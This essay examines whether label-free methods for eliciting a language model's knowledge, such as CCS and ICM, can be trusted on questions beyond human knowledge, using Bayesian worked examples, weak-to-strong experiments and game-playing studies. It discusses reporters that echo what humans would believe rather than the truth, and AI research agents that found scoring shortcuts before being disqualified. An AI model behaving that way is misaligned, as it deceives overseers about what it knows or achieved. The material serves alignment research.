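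If this were right, label-free elicitation from a base model could return only human opinion. A high score on a misconception test would show that the opinion was well informed, and there would be nothing further to carry over to knowledge no human holds.

Another participant offered a counterexample. A mother bakes cookies, and her children say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has already eaten them all. To continue the story well, a model has to write that the children find no cookies, as GPT-4 did, so it must keep track of what is in the kitchen separately from what the children believe. The example is convincing for the characters' beliefs but less so for the beliefs of people in general, because the story's author knows the cookies are gone, and the model could get the ending right by simulating the author.

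The experiment on guessing a blogger's gender is stronger evidence against the view. The base model that Wen and colleagues used did far better than their annotators. If a model held only average human opinion about who wrote an anonymous post, it should have done about as badly as they did. A defender could still answer that the model simulates the blogger, who knows their own gender. The participant's definition of simulation allows this answer, since it covers any process involving people whose output ends up in the training text, including a community of Wikipedia editors or a character in a novel.

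The definition is so broad that the view is hard to refute, but the view no longer implies that a base model contains only opinions. What people write depends on the world as well as on what they think. A table of drug trial results depends on what happened to the patients, whatever their doctors expected, so a model that predicts such tables well has to learn something about the drug. In the case of the useless treatment that every guideline recommends, no single writer has combined all the results. A model that did might predict the next trial better than the people who wrote the guidelines.

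The participant came close to conceding this. They agreed that "averaged" was the wrong word and that a large enough model could discover something no human had, provided that the training text contained enough evidence and the discovery helped to predict text. The stronger view then depends on which discoveries help. Knowing that the treatment is useless makes the tables easier to predict but the guidelines harder, because a model predicts guidelines best by knowing what experts believe. To predict both well, a model would need one feature for whether the treatment works and another for what experts believe. The stronger view is therefore wrong about what a base model can contain, but the objection to misconception tests still holds, since it requires only that the model also represent expert opinion.

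The view was also limited to models that have only been pretrained. Most models in use have had further training, often reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The same participant doubted that this creates a single agent with a single set of beliefs, and expected it to leave a narrower range of simulated characters. One of Farquhar's co-authors accepted that leaving such models out of their experiments was a significant limitation, but expected simulated knowledge to appear in those models too. If a model is a range of characters, there may be no single answer to what the model itself holds true, which would be a problem for the idea of a direct reporter.

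Some researchers try to use a model's ability to simulate judges. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model on a range of evaluators, from poor oversight to good, and then relying on its idea of an "ideal" evaluator in deployment. This approach might surpass any human judge if the model extrapolates from the difference between bad evaluators and better ones. The model might instead produce whatever people imagine an ideal evaluator would approve of. Tests on popular misconceptions are a poor way to tell which has happened, because a merely competent evaluator already rejects those misconceptions.

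### Looking for the confident feature

Burns's essay includes a direct reply to the problem of human opinion. Suppose a label-free search finds two features in a very capable model, one that tracks what humans would say and one that tracks what the model believes. Burns proposed comparing them on questions that only the model can answer. People don't know the answers, so the human-opinion feature should assign probabilities near 50%, while the model-belief feature should be confident that each answer is true or false. If one feature gives its preferred answers an average probability of 0.52 and the other gives them 0.93, the second is the one to keep.

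CCS already contains something like this check, because its confidence term penalises probabilities near 50/50. Training a probe only on questions people have no view on should therefore steer it away from human opinion without labels.

A reader objected that a human simulator could be confident and wrong, for instance when people think they have all the relevant information but have missed something subtle. Burns agreed that this often happens, but answered that researchers can run the check only on questions where people have no real opinion, then use the feature it selects on everything else. The reader accepted that this "might just work".

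It should work best on questions about specific facts that nobody has investigated and that the model has managed to infer. But experts who know nothing about a particular case may still have strong expectations. If nine out of ten candidate drugs fail, an expert will say that an untested one probably won't work, and a feature that simulates this expert will be near 0.1. Researchers would have to choose questions where the base rate doesn't strongly favor one answer, or compare the feature's confidence with the known failure rate. The model must also know the answers, or its own belief will be near 50/50 as well. And a model can be confident without knowing the answer. Canavan and colleagues found that elicitation methods are often overconfident on normative questions.

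The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a prize contest it held after publishing the ELK report. Some suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with what is really happening. The Center's counterexample was a reporter that uses the AI system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible, then answers as though that situation were real. On questions where people have no view, its answers would be consistent and confident but reflect no more knowledge than people have. Ordinary pretraining gives a model no obvious reason to develop this trick, but it would be a more serious concern if developers trained a model to pass the confidence check.

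The check fails when researchers apply it to questions on which experts are confident and wrong. On whether the useless treatment works, the expert-opinion feature gives a confident yes and the model's belief a confident no, so confidence doesn't show which is right. Burns proposed choosing the feature on questions where experts have no view. This works only if the chosen feature still tracks the model's belief on questions where experts do have one. The feature might instead track expert opinion wherever it exists and the model's own estimate only where it doesn't.

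| What the feature tracks | Popular misconception | Experts have no view | Experts are confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Confident and right | Near 50/50 | Confident and wrong |
| The model's belief, where the model knows the answer | Confident and right | Confident and right | Confident and right |
| Expert opinion if there is one, otherwise the model's belief | Confident and right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |

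Christiano and colleagues had described something close to this mixture. They imagined penalising a reporter for the amount of computation it uses, to discourage it from simulating a human. The reporter could reduce its computation by stopping as soon as it could show either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe it is safe. It would answer honestly in many cases but fail when a thief had made sure that nobody would notice the theft.

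Nobody knows how likely a pretrained model is to contain such a mixture. A model that mostly predicts human text could sensibly guess what a careful author will write next by deferring to experts on questions they have answered and working out the rest itself. The mixture passes both the misconception test and the confidence check, but of the 200 frontier questions, it would still get wrong all 60 that the experts confidently got wrong. To catch it, researchers would need questions that experts confidently get wrong but whose answers somebody can check.

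## The case that failure is informative and success is not

A middle position between these two holds that a misconception test can rule a method out but cannot certify one. A method that says cracking your knuckles causes arthritis has failed at something any careful reader could do, so nobody should trust it on questions beyond human knowledge. But as the sceptics point out, a method could pass by reporting expert opinion.

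### A worked update

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new method tracks truth, a 0.4 probability that it reports expert opinion and a 0.3 probability that it reports popular belief. These figures are invented for illustration. A method that tracks truth or reports expert opinion passes the test with probability 0.9, and one that reports popular belief passes with probability 0.1.

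After a pass, the researcher updates by multiplying each starting probability by its pass rate, which gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.03, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.66. After a failure, the researcher does the same with the failure rates.

| What the method does | Before the test | Pass rate | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
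| Reports expert opinion | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Reports popular belief | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The test leaves the odds of truth to expert opinion at 3 to 4, whatever the result. A failure is informative because it makes both explanations unlikely.

A pass does provide some evidence, raising the probability of truth-tracking from 0.30 to 0.41. The probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the starting figure, so if a failure would count against a method, a pass must count at least a little in its favour. But further passes can only eliminate the remaining probability that the method tracks popular belief, so they can never raise the probability of truth-tracking above 3/7, or about 0.43.

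A pass is much more reassuring for someone who would be satisfied with expert opinion, because it raises the probability that the method gives either the truth or expert opinion from 0.70 to 0.95. A company that wants to save money on expert labellers could reasonably rely on that.

The argument depends on the assumption that truth-tracking methods and expert simulators pass equally often. The next table uses the same starting probabilities but different pass rates.

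| Pass rates (truth, expert opinion, popular belief) | Truth after a pass | Expert opinion after a pass | Truth after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.95, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the second row, experts would usually fail the test, so truth-tracking is the most likely explanation for a pass. In the third row, the answer key repeats some of the experts' mistakes, which slightly favours the simulator.

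In the last row, a truth-tracking method passes only half the time, perhaps because the method is noisy or the model never absorbed the corrections. A failure then *raises* the probability that the method tracks truth, from 0.30 to 0.33. The middle position therefore needs a second assumption, that a truth-tracking method would nearly always pass.

*Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) describes a principle associated with the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, under which data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws. In the first row, the test nine times in ten exposes a method that reports popular belief, but only one time in ten exposes a method that simulates experts. It is therefore a severe test of the claim that a method does better than popular belief, but a very weak test of the claim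 that it does better than experts.

### Two ways in which present tests may be too easy

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, faced a similar problem in a different experiment. Collin Burns, who had led the work on CCS, was by then at OpenAI. The group wanted to know whether people could supervise models much more capable than themselves, so they had a weak model stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

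gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

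Burns and colleagues listed two ways this set-up differs from supervising superhuman models. The first, imitation saliency, is how easily a student can copy its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model that learns from human labels might simply reproduce human judgment. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. The experiment may therefore make the human-simulator failure look easier to avoid than it will be.

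Pretraining leakage is the other disanalogy. GPT-4's training text contained people answering similar questions, so the model had already been trained on examples of the performance that the researchers wanted to elicit. Nobody will have written down superhuman answers. A model might learn them only as a by-product of other learning, and Burns and colleagues expected such knowledge to be harder to elicit. They also conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best on tasks that are likely to appear in text. If so, leakage is a particular concern for ICM, which finds its labels by prompting the model with labelled examples.

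Misconception tests have the full leakage problem, because their answer keys come from published corrections. They also have a version of the imitation problem, because a method can pass by imitating experts.

Both disanalogies would make today's results look too good, which is the best reason to treat success and failure differently. If a method fails even when the truth is in the training text and imitating experts would be enough, it is hard to see why it would succeed without those advantages.

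Failure is less informative when a method may have failed because the model is too small. Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even where they contradict the weak labels. With small students this did slightly worse than plain training. With the largest student and the weakest supervisor, it raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Anyone who had tried the confidence term only on small models would have abandoned the most successful method in the paper's language experiments. A failure is therefore evidence against a method on models like the one tested, and somewhat weaker evidence against it on a far more capable model.

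### Checking how much the differences matter

Burns and colleagues proposed several ways to test whether the disanalogies are severe. One was to have third-grade children, who are about eight years old, supervise the strongest available models, and to compare the results with those from weak-model supervisors. Models are trained on plenty of text by and about children, so they could imitate a child's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's. This test would address imitation saliency but not leakage, because adults have written down the answers to almost any question a child could be asked.

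*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) later tried something close to this, using language models and people working under time limits as unreliable supervisors for text-writing tasks. The supervisors' errors tended to be systematic, coming from faulty reasoning or social bias, so methods designed for random noise may not correct them.

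The 2023 paper also recommends sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the result holds. Burns and colleagues did some of this for imitation. In one experiment they built a weak supervisor from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student then did little better than the supervisor. When they instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student did substantially better than its labels. The two sets of labels differed only in how easily the student could copy their errors.

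They also tried an extreme case in which each question stated the weak supervisor's answer and then asked the student for its own, which made copying trivial. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is more severe than the real problem, because the expert opinion a model might imitate is not normally stated in the question. But it shows that a method can recover most of the gap on the standard version of a task and almost none when imitation becomes easy.

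In an image-recognition experiment designed to test for leakage, students that had never seen labels in pretraining still did much better than their supervisor.

In their appendix on method, they take a position close to the middle one. They would see it as evidence of being on the wrong track if progress on the experimental problem never proved useful with current models, but they consider usefulness today "certainly not sufficient" for aligning superintelligence.

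### How little it takes to pass

A method's success on a benchmark is weak evidence that it finds truth if another method with no special claim to do so also succeeds. In January 2026 Shrivastava and colleagues made this comparison for ICM. In their simplest technique, they showed the model a few examples from the task with True and False assigned at random, then asked about a new one. They also extended the repeated-labelling method described earlier with a step that corrects contradictions.

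The table shows how much of a performance gap each technique recovered. The gap is between the untrained model, asked without examples, and the same model after prompting or fine-tuning with correct labels. In the fine-tuning tests, each technique supplied the labels. The ranges cover different datasets.

| Technique | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
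| Repeated labelling with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no information about which answers are true. They help because the examples show the model the task and the form the answer should take. On Alpaca's pairs of responses, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On the school mathematics problems, its accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. So these benchmarks mostly measure whether the model can identify the task and answer format.

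Shrivastava and colleagues doubt that label-free techniques would elicit superhuman knowledge, because the techniques may fail where some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. They point out that their test conditions were ideal for these techniques, because true and false items were roughly balanced, every item had an objective answer, and no common feature was more salient than the truth. The techniques' success so far is therefore about what one would expect whether or not they would fail elsewhere.

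Trying many methods makes a pass even more likely. Suppose a method that reports popular belief has a 0.1 chance of passing, and a researcher tries 20 variants of it. If the variants pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Real variants resemble each other, so the actual chance would be lower, but reporting only the best variant still makes the test much worse at ruling out even methods that report popular belief.

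Searches on this scale now happen. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the weak-to-strong problem and unlimited attempts at a scoring system that returned only the share of the performance gap recovered. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 on held-out chat data in five days. They also found shortcuts unrelated to learning from a weak supervisor, such as relying on the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually correct. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

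Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics data and 0.47 on new coding data. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. Some success carries over between datasets, but a high score on one is a poor guide to how much will carry over to another.

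### Failures that nobody would notice

Developers can often rely on an imperfect test because they will find out if it misled them. If a spam filter starts deleting invoices, its users complain. Canavan and colleagues, who found no technique that was reliable under harder conditions in their own experiments, argued in February 2026 that label-free elicitation lacks this protection. The methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to compare them with, so an inadequate method can go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

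Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, and 50 of them are illegal but would look innocent to any human reviewer. A detector that tracks truth flags those 50, but one that reports what a reviewer would think flags none, producing the same record as it would for a system that broke no laws. More months of use would produce more clean records without making the detector any more trustworthy.

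The argument depends on the harm of being wrong as well as on the evidence. Suppose the harm of trusting a method that does not track truth equals the benefit of trusting one that does. A developer should then deploy a method only if the probability that it tracks truth exceeds 0.5. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the probability must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. A pass in the worked example gives a probability of only 0.41, which is too low in either case.

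By contrast, where a company can still grade the results, it notices when a method doesn't carry over. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that the method had failed because they drew out the base model's preferences too crudely, not because it could not work. They could not have reached this diagnosis without a held-out score.

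ICM has had a more successful trial on a production model. Wen and colleagues used it to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant without human labels, and the assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A production reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored the responses. The trial is good evidence that ICM works at scale on the kind of quality a reward model can score, but it provides little evidence about questions on which the reward model would share the experts' mistakes.

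### Whether any success could count

Under the middle position, no test that researchers could run would support any method. Every test needs an answer key, so somebody must know the answers, and a sceptic can always suggest that the method simulates that person. If success never counts for this reason, researchers would have no evidence for choosing among the methods that had not yet failed. Developers would also have little reason to try to meet a standard that no method could meet.

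This objection is strong against the slogan that success is uninformative, but weaker against the calculation behind it. In the calculation, success is evidence of truth-tracking whenever expert simulators pass less often than truth-tracking methods. On a test that expert simulators pass only 30% of the time, a single pass raises the probability of truth-tracking from 0.30 to 0.64. A second pass on an independent test of the same kind raises it to 0.86, and a third to 0.95. Five annotators were enough to show that imitating people would score poorly on one such test, guessing a blogger's gender.

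Two tests by the same team may not be independent, because they may share a flaw, and a method that exploits it will pass both. In the discussion of Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one participant proposed a practical standard that partly deals with this. A technique would deserve real enthusiasm if it solved 90% of the problem across reasonably analogous stress tests, including new ones built by other people, and did not seem to exploit a gap between benchmarks and reality. Even then, the participant recommended it only for situations where solving 90% of the problem helps.

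Passing more tests would not remove all doubt. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could pass their own harder tests and still fail on a real task, because the task might contain a difficulty nobody foresaw. Suppose 0.04 of the original 0.40 for expert opinion belongs to a simulator good enough to pass every test that people can build. Passing tests then cannot raise the probability that the method tracks truth above 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88. That would justify deployment where the possible harm equals the possible benefit, but would be slightly too low where the harm is ten times the benefit.

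## Whether it matters that the correction was written down

The correct answer to every question in TruthfulQA was published before any model took the test, and a model trained on web text has probably read most of those answers. Even if success on these questions comes from recall, it may carry over to questions with no published answer, because a label-free method depends on the form an answer takes inside the model rather than on how the model came to hold it. If a model marks a statement as true in the same way whether it read the answer or worked it out, a method that finds this mark on the question about cracked knuckles could also find it on the useless treatment that every guideline recommends. But success on the knuckles question is no guide to the treatment if the mark appears only on statements whose answers the model has read.

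### Rival theories with the names removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on automated scientific discovery, includes a small experiment on recall. A 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI was given pairs of rival explanations and had to identify which one was a reinterpretation, roughly a new, simpler account that fits the same observations.

Three of the five pairs came from the history of science. Dark energy competed with grey dust as the reason distant supernovae look faint, relativity with Lorentz's aether theory, and quasicrystals with the view that ordinary crystals had grown together in a misleading pattern. The researchers constructed the other two pairs as controls. They ran each pair 12 times in each of three conditions: with the usual names, with every identifier replaced by an arbitrary one, and with the identifiers replaced and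 the statistics on how well each theory fits the data removed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Episode | Names given | Renamed, with statistics | Renamed, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
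| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that on these five episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging. Relativity, the exception where accuracy stayed high, seems to support this. It was the only episode the renaming failed to disguise, because the theory contains the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which a well-read model can recognise whatever the symbols are called. But a formula that distinctive might also give the model enough to judge the theories on their merits, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

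The constructed episodes are a bigger problem for the recall explanation. Nobody has written their history, so the model presumably couldn't remember which side won. It still chose correctly in 20 of 24 trials with the original names, but in only 6 of 24 after renaming. On dark energy and quasicrystals combined, it went from 20 of 24 to 11 of 24. Renaming therefore lowered accuracy at least as much where there was nothing to recall. Renaming also removes meaning, because a reader can infer a good deal about how a substance behaves from the word "dust" but nothing from an arbitrary label. The paper notes that renaming alone can change a model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic. A better disguise would use unfamiliar names that describe the objects equally well.

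The 60 trials also provide less evidence than 60 independent trials would, because they cover only five episodes, and 12 repeats of one question to one model are closer to one observation than to 12. If the trials were independent, the probability of scoring 87% by guessing would be about five in a billion. The paper's paired comparison of the named and renamed trials gives a much less extreme p-value of 0.03. This is reasonable evidence that names mattered to this model on these episodes, but it is too little to estimate how often models rely on recall, and the model is small by current standards.

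The same experiment wouldn't work on most of TruthfulQA. Replacing "knuckles" and "arthritis" with arbitrary labels makes the question unanswerable, because the answer depends on facts about the world rather than the question's structure. A model could most easily have learned those facts from the published correction. It seems safe to assume that models rely heavily on recall to answer misconception items. Whether this limits what we can learn from those items depends on how models represent truths absent from their training data.

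### What co-occurrence predicts for an unwritten claim

Ravfogel and colleagues traced the truth feature to the tendency of true statements to occur near each other. They also worked out how a small network could track truth by comparing the stated answer with the one it has stored.

Take a simplified version of their network in which all the weights are equal. When the network reads "France" in a statement about capitals, it adds a term for Paris and subtracts one for France. When it reads "Paris" as the answer, it does the reverse, and when it reads "Rome", it adds Italy and subtracts Rome. The sums for a true and a false statement are:

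France, Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

France, Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

All the terms cancel in the true statement, but four remain in the false one. If these are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the squared length of their sum is 4. A later step rescales the network's activations, which turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can read. The rescaling also makes the network more confident about the next fact when the last one was true.

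Suppose the training text never gives the capital of some country, so the network has stored nothing about it. The country's name then contributes nothing to the sum, which is Italy − Rome if the statement names Rome and Egypt − Cairo if it names Cairo. The squared length is 2 either way, halfway between its values for true and false statements. On this account, a claim that no text asserts or denies gets no truth value unless the model can find an answer to compare it with in some other way.

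A large model may well have one, since it could work out an answer in its early layers and compare it with the statement in later ones. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that real text is full of logical connections that their artificial language lacks. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, whether or not anybody has written it down. But training doesn't directly favor extending a model's truth feature to claims that never appear in the training text, because those claims can't help to predict that text. If the model does mark such a claim as true or false, that has to be a by-product of a mechanism it learned on other claims.

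It is unclear how general that mechanism is. When Ravfogel and colleagues moved from the artificial language to English sentences, they trained each small model on a single kind of fact, such as where people work, and left transfer between kinds of fact to later research. The truth feature also depended on false examples, at least in networks that learned all their own weights. It appeared when only one example in a thousand was false, but not when none were. A model's training text constantly contrasts truth with falsehood on popular misconceptions, but it has no marked truths and falsehoods on questions no human can answer.

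The account has some support in a full-sized language model. When two false sentences came before a statement about which language somebody speaks, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Pushing the model's activations towards the "true" side of its truth feature raised the probability again. These experiments only covered facts that the training text contains.

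The co-occurrence account predicts a less welcome result for questions that experts get wrong. Suppose 90% of the careful texts that mention the useless treatment recommend it, while only 50% of the careless ones do. A recommendation then multiplies the odds that a text is careful by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth. A model that uses the claim to predict how accurate the rest of the text will be should treat the false recommendation as a sign of accuracy. If the model's truth feature developed from this habit, it would classify the recommendation as true.

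Label-free elicitation is therefore more promising for questions that informed people haven't answered than for questions they get wrong. If they haven't answered a question, the model either has no answer or has one it worked out itself. But the incentive that produced the truth feature favours the error when informed people are wrong.

### Conclusions the model could not have read

Simple deductions can show whether a model marks truths it was never told. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They used 30 patterns of argument, each filled in with 20 topics, from a collection published after the models. Each valid conclusion had a corrupted version that differed by one edit, such as a reversed claim or two swapped names.

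The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, so it scored exactly 50%. Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the model's activations, using correct labels from 29 of the patterns, and tested it on the one left out. The probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than a corrupted one about 96% of the time. Some of this could come from wording, since a simple measure of word overlap reached 76%. But the probe still reached 90% on pairs that used essentially the same words in a different order. The probe detected almost no difference in the first few layers and reached full accuracy about halfway through the network, as one would expect if the model computes validity as it processes the question.

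This is direct evidence that a linear probe can read a truth from a model even when no one has written that truth down. However, the probe learned from correct labels, so the experiment does not show that a method without labels would have found the same feature. The experiment also tested truths that any careful person could check, so a model that simulated a competent logician would give the same verdicts as one that tracked validity directly.

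The same researchers found a limit with a second task, in which an ant moves across a grid and the model must say whether it ends on a given square. They took the wrong squares from the correct endings of other paths, so the square alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On paths of two or three steps, the probe ranked a correct square above a wrong one 70% of the time. On longer paths, which the model could not follow silently, the figure fell to 58%, not far above guessing. Simple reading works only when the model can compute the answer while it processes the question.

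A method for unsolved questions therefore needs a way to report that the model has no answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a third category, "neither", for cases where a model has too little support for either a statement or its negation. The paper also reports that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable truth directions, which is a reason not to read too much into any one probe. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied a three-way probe of this kind to 12 models and treated "neither" as suspended belief.

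These probes learn the third category from labelled examples, whereas CCS doesn't have one. On questions the model can't answer, CCS's confidence term would still push the probe towards a firm yes or no, based on whatever difference between the paired statements was available. The answers could be consistent and confident without reflecting any knowledge.

### A vision model that had never seen a label

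One of OpenAI's experiments on weak supervision removed pretraining leakage. Burns's group used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from pictures without captions or category names. The weak supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, guessed the categories of 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The researchers trained a linear probe on DINO's activations to reproduce those guesses, then scored the probe against the correct labels on 10,000 other photographs.

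| DINO network | AlexNet's accuracy | DINO trained on AlexNet's guesses | DINO trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The probe classified more photographs correctly than the supervisor it learned from, although DINO was trained without object names. DINO must already have grouped the photographs roughly as the class names do, in a form simple enough for a linear probe to learn from labels that were wrong more than 40% of the time. This suggests that a simple method can recover information that nobody spelled out for the model in training.

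Object classes are still very different from knowledge no human holds. People named them because they are easy to see, and photographers usually put the object in the middle of the frame. DINO learns by producing matching descriptions for different crops of the same picture, which encourages it to represent the object the crops share. Nothing comparable guarantees that the truth about an obscure medical question will be prominent in a language model. Removing the leakage also removed human opinion as an alternative to the truth, because DINO doesn't represent what people believe about a photograph, so the probe could not find those beliefs by mistake.

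AlexNet's guesses also helped, because they were right more than half the time with 1,000 classes to choose from, which gave the probe a fairly precise training signal. Nobody has a supervisor that good for questions beyond human knowledge.

An experiment with chess puzzles in the same paper was less encouraging. GPT-4's training data included games by fairly strong players, but these record the moves people played, which are often not the best. Burns's group fine-tuned models on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, which improved their overall accuracy. On hard puzzles, rated 2000 or above, the fine-tuned models did no better than the originals and sometimes slightly worse. The models may not have known the answers to the hard puzzles, or training on easy puzzles may not have taught them to give those answers. The result is a reason for caution about any plan that identifies a truth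 feature on easy questions and then trusts it on hard ones.

### Burns and Christiano on truths beyond human knowledge

Burns and Christiano discussed the general question under Burns's 2022 essay. Burns gave a 75–80% probability there that a very capable model will either represent truths no human knows in a simple way or be easy to change so that it does. Burns added that most of this probability came from the second possibility. If "most" means more than half, Burns gave less than a 40% probability that such truths will be simply represented by default.

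Burns guessed that Christiano's "better than even" might mean 60%, so their estimates are close. They disagreed more about whether Burns had given good reasons.

Christiano agreed that a model could continue a list of correct superhuman answers and, on a suitable reading of "represent", that it must then represent truth. It remained unclear how hard that representation would be to decode, since a model can contain the answer in a form that takes a great deal of further computation to extract. Christiano wanted a reason to think that "report the truth" is a simpler procedure than "use everything you know to give the answer that minimises the training loss". For the useless treatment, the second procedure gives whatever answer will appear in the next guideline. Christiano did not find the essay very convincing on this point, but thought something rather strange would have to happen for all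 of Burns's suggested approaches to fail.

Burns replied that current models represent sentiment, such as whether a review is hostile, in a simple way, and expected future models to represent truth similarly. Burns invited Christiano to name a relevant difference, and the co-occurrence account supplies one. A reviewer's mood affects the wording of nearly every sentence in a review, so representing it helps a model throughout the text. A truth that no writer knows can affect text only indirectly, for example through the figures in a table of trial results. The model may still have to infer such a truth, but it would use it far less often in training, so training would do less to make the model represent it in a convenient form.

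Christiano also questioned how much the CCS results proved. A model must contain features very close to what it is about to output, so it is no surprise that a probe can match the accuracy of simply asking. The deduction experiments support this doubt. Villuri and colleagues found that the difference between Qwen3-0.6B's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a valid conclusion above a corrupted one 89% of the time, against 96% for the probe. The model had always answered "yes" because its scores all fell on the same side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point.

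So the probe mostly recovered information that was already in the output scores. That is harmless when the question is whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But when a model's output mostly predicts what people would write, a probe that recovers the same information will return human opinion.

### Concepts from chess and Go

Burns had also worried in the essay that a model might have knowledge that no human has and never connect it to language. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has superhuman concepts that correspond to no sentence in any language. Christiano was most concerned about this possibility, especially for future models whose beliefs are less tied to human text. He suggested testing label-free methods on systems that play Go. Burns agreed and was already working on something similar.

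Board games are well suited to testing for knowledge no human holds. The best systems play far better than any person, and the result of a game shows who was winning, with no need for expert opinion. A system that learned only by playing against itself has also read no corrections and has no model of what human experts think.

Such systems nevertheless represent many concepts that people have names for. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that simple regressions could recover many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player, although it had never seen a human game. For Go, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses the comments in 10,000 annotated games to train linear probes for players' terms, which were easiest to extract from the later layers. Both results show that a concept can be readable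 without training on human text, but the researchers knew which concepts they were looking for.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. Their method resembles CCS in that it looks for a linear direction in the activations using contrasting pairs and no human labels. The pairs come from AlphaZero's own search, which considers several ways a game might continue and prefers some to others. The method finds a direction v such that

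v · (activations for the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations for the rejected line)

across many positions where the same idea seems to be at work. Schut and colleagues then discarded concepts that a weaker network could not learn from examples, and concepts that human games already expressed well. They taught some of the rest to four grandmasters by showing them positions along with AlphaZero's choices, and the grandmasters improved on new positions of the same type.

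This is close to an existence proof for Burns's side. AlphaZero encoded knowledge that the strongest human players lacked, and a method that used no human labels found some of it along simple directions in the model's activations. The grandmasters' improvement provided a check that did not require anyone to know the concepts in advance.

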